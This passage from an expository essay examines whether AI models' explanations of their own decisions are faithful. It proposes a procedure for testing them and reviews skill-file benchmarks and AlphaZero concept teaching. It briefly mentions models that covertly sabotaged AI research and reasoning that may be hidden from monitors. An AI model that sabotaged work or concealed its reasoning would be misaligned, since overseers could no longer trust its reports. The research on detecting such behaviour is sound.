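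As a further control, Eftekharizadeh built another pattern by the same procedure after scrambling the information about which option each sentence had named. This pattern could not carry the sentence's content, yet altering it produced 61 to 76% of the same effect, so most of the apparent result had come from disturbing the model in that particular way. In a fourth model, one measurement passed its control, but it is hard to interpret because the alterations being compared differed in size. Eftekharizadeh concludes only that nobody has yet established that the explanations use the sentence, and notes that they still might.

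Despite this objection, a knowledge engineer can check whether an explanation names what changed the answer by changing the question and reading the explanation. The planted sentence changed most of the answers and the explanations almost never named it, so they were unfaithful, however the model produced them. The objection matters more when she plans to trust reports about situations she can't test, such as a pump failure that happens once in ten years, because then she needs to know about the model's inner workings. Reports that were right about common cases are more likely to be right about rare ones if they drew on the real process than if they repeated common sense.

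Atkinson and colleagues have tried to detect this difference by looking inside the models. They measured which parts of a model mattered for choosing and which mattered for reporting, and compared the two in 32 pairs of models trained on the same people. A similarity of 1 would mean that the same parts mattered in the same proportions. The average was 0.34 in the faithful models and 0.08 in the unfaithful ones. The result is promising because the measure doesn't require anyone to read the reports. However, all the faithful models were built on the later checkpoint of the 32-billion-parameter model and all the unfaithful ones on the earlier checkpoint, so the measure may have picked up some other effect of longer training.

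Another way to look inside is to have a network translate the model's internal state into English, as Anthropic's natural language autoencoders do. A second network tries to rebuild the state from the English, and the closer it gets, the better the translation scores. Šekrst and Geld object that a sentence can identify a state without describing it correctly, much as a colleague could find the right pump from "the pump Ray always complains about" without learning what was wrong with it. The translation is another verbal report that somebody still has to test.

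The Anthropic researchers consider changing a model's internal features a better way to test an explanation of how it reached an answer. When they asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, they saw an internal feature for Texas become active before the model answered "Austin". They replaced that feature with one for California, and the model answered "Sacramento". That change would have been very unlikely if they had been wrong about what the feature represented.

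### A procedure for testing a self-report

Most users of a language model can't record its internal activity, but they can change its input. When Anthropic's researchers investigate models that covertly sabotaged AI research, they read the models' written reasoning but treat it cautiously. They also look at how the behaviour changed in similar runs and when they removed parts of the situation. The steps below apply the same idea to a model that advises on when to shut down pumps.

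1. Collect decisions before asking for any explanation. Give the model a few hundred cases, each in a new conversation, and repeat some of them. If it decides the same case differently from one run to the next, no fixed rule will describe it perfectly, and the repeats show how close a perfect report could come.

2. Ask for a rule that someone could get wrong. "I weigh all the relevant factors" predicts nothing. "I shut the pump down if the bearing is above 80 degrees" does. Ask several times in new conversations and with different wording, and treat any part of the account that keeps changing as a guess.

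3. Change one detail at a time. If the model says it goes by the temperature, move a pump from 78 to 82 degrees and leave everything else alone. Then change something the model didn't mention, such as the temperature that morning. An unmentioned detail that changes the decision is an omission in the report.

4. Plant an influence that ought not to matter. Add a sentence saying that the supervisor thinks the pump is fine, and run the same cases with and without it. If the decisions move, check whether the explanations and the written reasoning mention the supervisor. Subtract the switches that happen by chance before working out the rate.

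5. Compare the report with an outsider's guess. Describe the job to another model, without showing it any of the decisions, and ask what rule a system like this would probably follow. Then use both rules to predict the decisions in 200 held-out cases. If the report gets 168 right and the guess gets 166, the report has told the engineer almost nothing that common sense wouldn't. If the guess gets only 120, the report contains something specific to this model. A close relative of the model makes a stricter outsider than an unrelated one.

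6. Include cases where common sense and the model's habits disagree. A report that is right only about sensible decisions may not be about the model at all. If it is possible to train a copy, give the copy an arbitrary rule that no manual contains, and see whether it can state that one. Success shows only that the copy could report a rule of that type.

7. Use the chain of thought for what it contains. A sentence about ignoring a faulty sensor is worth following up. The absence of such a sentence is not evidence that the model trusted the sensor, especially if the company that made the model may have penalised certain kinds of reasoning during training.

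8. Look inside only if the stakes justify it and the model is open enough to allow it. Alter the internal state that supposedly carries the cause, and see whether the decision changes as predicted. Repeat the alteration with a scrambled version of the same pattern, and count only the difference.

9. Judge each part of the account separately. The model may be right about the bearing and wrong about the weather. Keep the parts that predicted its decisions, drop the others, and run the tests again whenever the company updates the model, because a new version may decide differently and go on giving the old explanation.

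## Getting a model to write instructions that work

Someone who needs a job done may care only whether a model's account of the job helps whoever follows it. Researchers can test this by comparing a follower's performance with and without the account. Faithfulness tests instead measure whether the account matches how the model does the job, which doesn't determine whether it helps.

Claude 3.5 Haiku's explanation that it added by carrying the one did not match the internal steps that produced its answer. A child who followed the explanation would still add correctly, whereas an accurate description of those steps would leave the child wondering how to estimate the total. An explanation can also be merely plausible, sounding sensible without describing the internal steps or helping anyone. "Inspect the pump carefully and consider every likely cause" might please a manager, but it would not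 help an apprentice find a blocked strainer.

Biederman and Shiffrar tested their chick-sexing sheet on human novices, and Cho and colleagues did the same with their tutoring guides. Researchers can also test instructions on a language model, repeating the test thousands of times with no memory carried over from earlier attempts.

### Skill files and SkillsBench

A skill file contains instructions that a model reads before doing a particular type of task. Its main document has a name, a one-line description and the instructions, and may come with scripts and reference material. The model first reads only the names and descriptions of the available files, then opens the ones that appear relevant. In *SoK*, a survey of the field, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) compare these files to procedural memory, which holds how to do things rather than facts.

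A skill file can be much less complete than an expert system's rules. PUFF could apply only its rules, while a model also uses broad general knowledge to interpret the instructions, as an experienced social worker does with a rule about suspicious bruises.

In *SkillsBench*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured how much these files help on 87 tasks from eight fields. The tasks include estimating flood risk from river data and scheduling machines in a factory, and most would take a human specialist more than an hour. For each task, they had one or more "curated" skill files, which people had written or selected for that kind of work. They rejected any file that contained the answer to the particular task. A program passes or fails each result, so the scores don't depend on a judge's opinion.

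They ran the tasks with and without the curated files on 18 configurations, each pairing a model with a program that lets it open files and run commands. The files raised the average pass rate from 33.9% to 50.5%. Every configuration improved, by 4.1 to 25.7 percentage points.

The flood task was one of those that improved most. Without a file, models tried simple thresholds or unsuitable statistical methods, and 1.9% of attempts passed. The curated file named the Log-Pearson Type III distribution, which US government hydrologists use to estimate how often a river will flood, and explained how to calculate it. The pass rate rose to 68.5%. The models' training data very probably included this distribution, so the file may have helped mainly by singling it out from the many other methods in that data as the one hydrologists use.

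The average gain is probably larger than most users would see, because the researchers drew the benchmark's files from the top quarter by their own quality score and dropped candidate tasks on which a file made no measurable difference. Even so, the curated files lowered the pass rate on 13 of the 87 tasks. In some of these, the file gave an elaborate method where a simple one would have worked, or a general recipe that replaced a better approach the model would have taken by itself. Tasks with short or medium-length files gained about 20 points, while the five tasks with the longest files gained 0.7.

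### Files that models wrote for themselves

On three of the configurations, Li and colleagues also had the model write its own files. In one session, the model read the task and looked around the computer the task would run on. It was told to write reusable guidance and not to solve the task. A fresh session of the same model then attempted the task with only those files.

| Configuration | No file | Self-written files | Curated files |
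|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Opus 4.7 | 43.0% | 34.9% | 61.2% |
| Codex with GPT-5.5 | 46.8% | 35.5% | 66.5% |
| Gemini CLI with Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.0% | 24.5% | 60.8% |

Opus 4.7 attempted each of the 87 tasks three times in each condition, for 261 attempts per condition. It passed about 112 without a file, about 160 with the curated files, and only about 91 with files it had written itself. Its own files lowered its pass rate by 8.1 points compared with using no file, and the drops for the other two configurations were 11.3 and 11.5 points.

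The data are missing three attempts with self-written files for each of the first two configurations and eight for Gemini. If the researchers counted these as failures, the missing attempts account for at most about 1 point of each of the first two losses and 3 points of Gemini's, so the rest of each loss needs another explanation.

To find one, the researchers read the records of 12 attempts, which they chose mostly because the results with and without the files differed so much. They found several causes:

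- In 10 of 12 attempts by Codex and Gemini CLI, the model never opened or mentioned the files. Whatever they contained could not have affected the result.
- In Claude Code, both sessions shared a single attempt, and writing sometimes used it up. On one task, the model had already made a correct 3D file while preparing its instructions. It left the file in a temporary folder, as it had been told not to solve the task, and the record ends while it was still writing.
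- Some files were confidently wrong. In a task about a scanned object, the model wrote that the measurements were in millimetres and called this a "critical gotcha". The later sessions ran its conversion script without question and got a mass that was wrong by a factor of 1,000. The curated file warned against this very assumption.
- One of the model's own files worked better than the curated one because it was almost an answer key. The model had written it on the same computer on which it would be tested, and it listed the exact components to repair.

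Even the millimetre mistake is less clear than it looks, because the researchers later changed that test to accept answers in millimetres as well.

These causes make the result a poor measure of how well a model knows its own methods. Neither an unopened file nor an attempt that ends before the follower has started tells us anything about the author's self-knowledge. The model writing the instructions also had to give general advice before doing the job, and the same kind of request led Ray to quote the manual's temperature limit. The model might have written better instructions if it had described a solution it had just completed.

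It also matters who follows the instructions. A model learns little from reading its own advice, so even a true account might not raise its score. A weaker model or a human novice would have more to gain, as Cho and colleagues' novices did from GPT-4o's guide, although that guide drew on experts' replies.

The size of the loss also varies with the details of the experiment. Jiang and colleagues report that an earlier version of SkillsBench found an average loss of only 1.3 points from self-written files. In all of these experiments, a model's unaided advice to itself has been of little or no use.

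### Revising a file against results

TEIRESIAS and ripple-down rules both relied on experts to correct a program after seeing it fail, rather than to state good rules at the start. This approach also works much better for skill files than unaided writing does.

In *SkillEvolver*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 write files for 83 of the SkillsBench tasks. For each task, four fresh sessions, each with a different plan, attempted a practice version with the same structure but different data and filenames. The model then wrote a file based on what the successful attempts had and the failed ones lacked. Four more sessions used the file, and the model fixed whatever in it had misled them. Another session checked each draft for details copied from the practice data.

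On the real tasks, Opus 4.6 passed 29.9% of attempts without an instruction file and 32.0% with a file it had written in one go. It passed 48.2% with a file from the first round and 56.9% with one from the second, compared with 43.6% with curated files. Much of the improvement therefore came from watching attempts at the job before writing, and testing the instructions on a follower added 8.7 points.

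A rule that fits the practice cases can still fail elsewhere. One task was to fill in a California small-claims form. The model passed all four attempts without a file but failed all five with one. The practice version used a medical form, and the model concluded from it that it should leave a field blank if the case description didn't mention it. That works for medical forms, but the court form has boxes that must be marked "no" in such cases. The second round used the same medical form, so it only strengthened the bad rule.

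Tao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Skill∞*, a paper from October, took revision further. They started each task with a file that contained only general advice, and had a model improve it as follows:

1. It runs the current file on practice tasks and reads the full record of what the follower did.
2. It looks for the action that caused a failure.
3. It writes one or two revised files. For each, it predicts what will improve and what result would prove the prediction wrong.
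4. It scores the revised files on practice tasks.
5. A separate session, which cannot see the model's reasoning, rejects any revision that changes nothing important, that the follower never opened, or that is unusable.
6. It chooses a version to keep working on, or stops. It can write at most four revised files for each task.

These steps are also in a skill file, which the model improved using the same procedure. While revising the file, it found that it had twice accepted a new version of some instructions although the same test was still failing. It added a rule that a new version that ties with the old one must show progress on the failure it was meant to fix.

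The researchers compared the results on the 83 real tasks, with five attempts at each. All the scores below are for GPT-6 Luna running in Codex.

| Files | Pass rate |
|---|---|
| None | 45.5% |
| Self-written in one go | 42.9% |
| Zhang and colleagues' method | 54.5% |
| Skill∞ with its original procedure | 55.9% |
| Curated | 56.4% |
| Skill∞ with its improved procedure | 60.7% |

Skill∞ beat the curated files by 4.3 points, or about 18 more passes in 415 attempts. Much of this lead came from the five mathematics tasks, where Skill∞ passed 92% of attempts and the curated files passed 40%. Without them, the lead would be a little over 1 point. The curated files were clearly better for cybersecurity, natural science and finance. But Skill∞ also led when the researchers used an older model (66.5% to 61.2%) and when they replaced Codex with another program (56.9% to 53.3%). Its overall advantage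 is therefore probably real, but small and uneven.

### Where the knowledge came from

As feedback, the model in Tao and colleagues' method could read the practice tasks' tests and reference solutions, as well as the records of attempts and the test results. This makes the 60.7% doubtful evidence that a model can state its know-how better than human specialists can state theirs.

In one example, the task was to export the parts of a 3D scene, both separately and merged into groups. All five attempts with the starting skill file failed. On the practice version, all 60 separate parts were correct, but the merged ones were in the wrong places. The model read the program that had produced the correct answers, which assigned each part to its nearest named group and converted the coordinates before merging. The model added both rules to the skill file, along with a script to apply them, and all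 five attempts at the real task then passed.

The finished file is useful, but it doesn't describe the model's earlier method, because that method was wrong. The model learned the right one from somebody else's solution and wrote it down, more like a knowledge engineer than an expert reporting know-how.

The people who wrote the curated files had no such chance to revise them using practice versions of these tasks. Barry Jacobsen's soybean rules improved when he could correct them, and the curated files might too. A fairer comparison would give human authors the same practice tasks, reference solutions and number of revisions as the model.

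The method also needs a program that can mark each attempt. A 3D file can be checked in moments, but running a waterworks pump to failure four times to improve instructions about its bearings is impractical. Without such a program, an engineer could still have a colleague follow the model's instructions on old cases and send each failure back to the model with the right answer, but they would cover far fewer cases.

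Quick feedback may sometimes make the file unnecessary. Chacko, Islam and colleagues (2026) found in *When Skills Don't Help* that written know-how, including lessons distilled from past attempts, brought no statistically detectable improvement where the environment already gave the model fast, exact feedback. They suggest that such feedback corrects a model much as a file would, but offer this only as a hypothesis because their sample was small and the model already succeeded so often that a file could add little. If they are right, Skill∞'s files work partly because they pass on what the tests revealed in practice to a follower who can't see the tests.

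A higher pass rate also doesn't show that the follower used the method in the file, since a capable model may succeed despite bad instructions and a weak one may fail despite good ones. *MIND-Skill* (Li, Cai and colleagues, 2026) therefore adds another test. One model turns a record of a successful attempt into a skill file, and a second model tries the task with the file but without the record. A third model then judges whether the second attempt followed the same strategy as the original, such as collecting every page of results before counting them. This tests whether the file accurately describes the visible procedure, as well as whether it is useful. It can't show whether the file accurately describes the internal mechanism, because two models could take the same visible steps for different internal reasons.

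### Teaching grandmasters what AlphaZero had learned

AlphaZero, a chess program from Google DeepMind, plays better than any human and learned by playing against itself, without studying human games. It doesn't produce language, so nobody can ask it how it plays. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for its ideas in its internal numbers and tried to teach those ideas to four of the world's best players.

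Before it moves, AlphaZero explores many possible continuations. The researchers took the continuation it preferred and others it had rejected, and recorded the network's internal numbers at each step. They then searched for a weighting that used as few of these numbers as possible and gave the preferred continuation a higher total than the rejected ones. If one number were always 3 in the preferred continuation and 1 in the others, a weight on that number alone would be enough. Each weighting represented a possible chess idea, and the researchers used it to find other positions involving that idea.

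They kept an idea only if it contained something found in AlphaZero's games but not in human ones, and if examples of it helped another AI program improve at similar positions.

The grandmasters worked from examples and never received a rule in words. They first chose moves in a set of puzzles, then saw AlphaZero's choices and the continuations it had considered for those puzzles, and finally tried new puzzles based on the same ideas. A move counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's. An earlier version of the paper, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), gives their scores.

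| Grandmaster | Before teaching | After teaching |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 33% | 58% |
| 3 | 25% | 42% |
| 4 | 38% | 44% |

All four players improved, but they were tested on very few puzzles. The percentages are consistent with tests of 12 puzzles for three of the players and 16 for the fourth. If so, the group went from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24, and the fourth player got only one more puzzle right.

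The later puzzles may also have been easier, since the researchers could not make sure that the two sets were equally hard. The study had no comparison group of untaught players. The players might have picked up a general sense of how AlphaZero plays rather than the particular ideas. Including some new puzzles on ideas they had not studied would have helped to distinguish between these two kinds of learning.

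The scoring may also have missed some learning. In their comments on the final puzzles, the grandmasters often mentioned AlphaZero's move but then chose another, which counted as wrong.

Their comments on individual positions suggest what they learned. In one puzzle, a grandmaster developed a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first placed the bishop where it would provoke the opponent into advancing a pawn, which weakened the defence around the opponent's king, and then moved it back to the natural square. The grandmaster called this "clever". This player found none of AlphaZero's moves in the four puzzles on this idea before the teaching, and two out of four afterwards. The players apparently did not learn another idea, valuing space above captured pieces. One player found AlphaZero's move in a puzzle on it before the teaching but missed the move in another puzzle afterwards.

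Schut and colleagues found the ideas hard to label without oversimplifying them. They roughly describe one as moving pieces dynamically across the whole board. That description may well be true, but a player would learn almost nothing from it. The example positions were more useful.

The researchers have some evidence that their method finds ideas AlphaZero uses. When they applied it to familiar chess themes and strengthened the corresponding pattern inside the network, AlphaZero solved more puzzles on those themes. This is weaker evidence about the new ideas, for which no ready-made set of puzzles exists.
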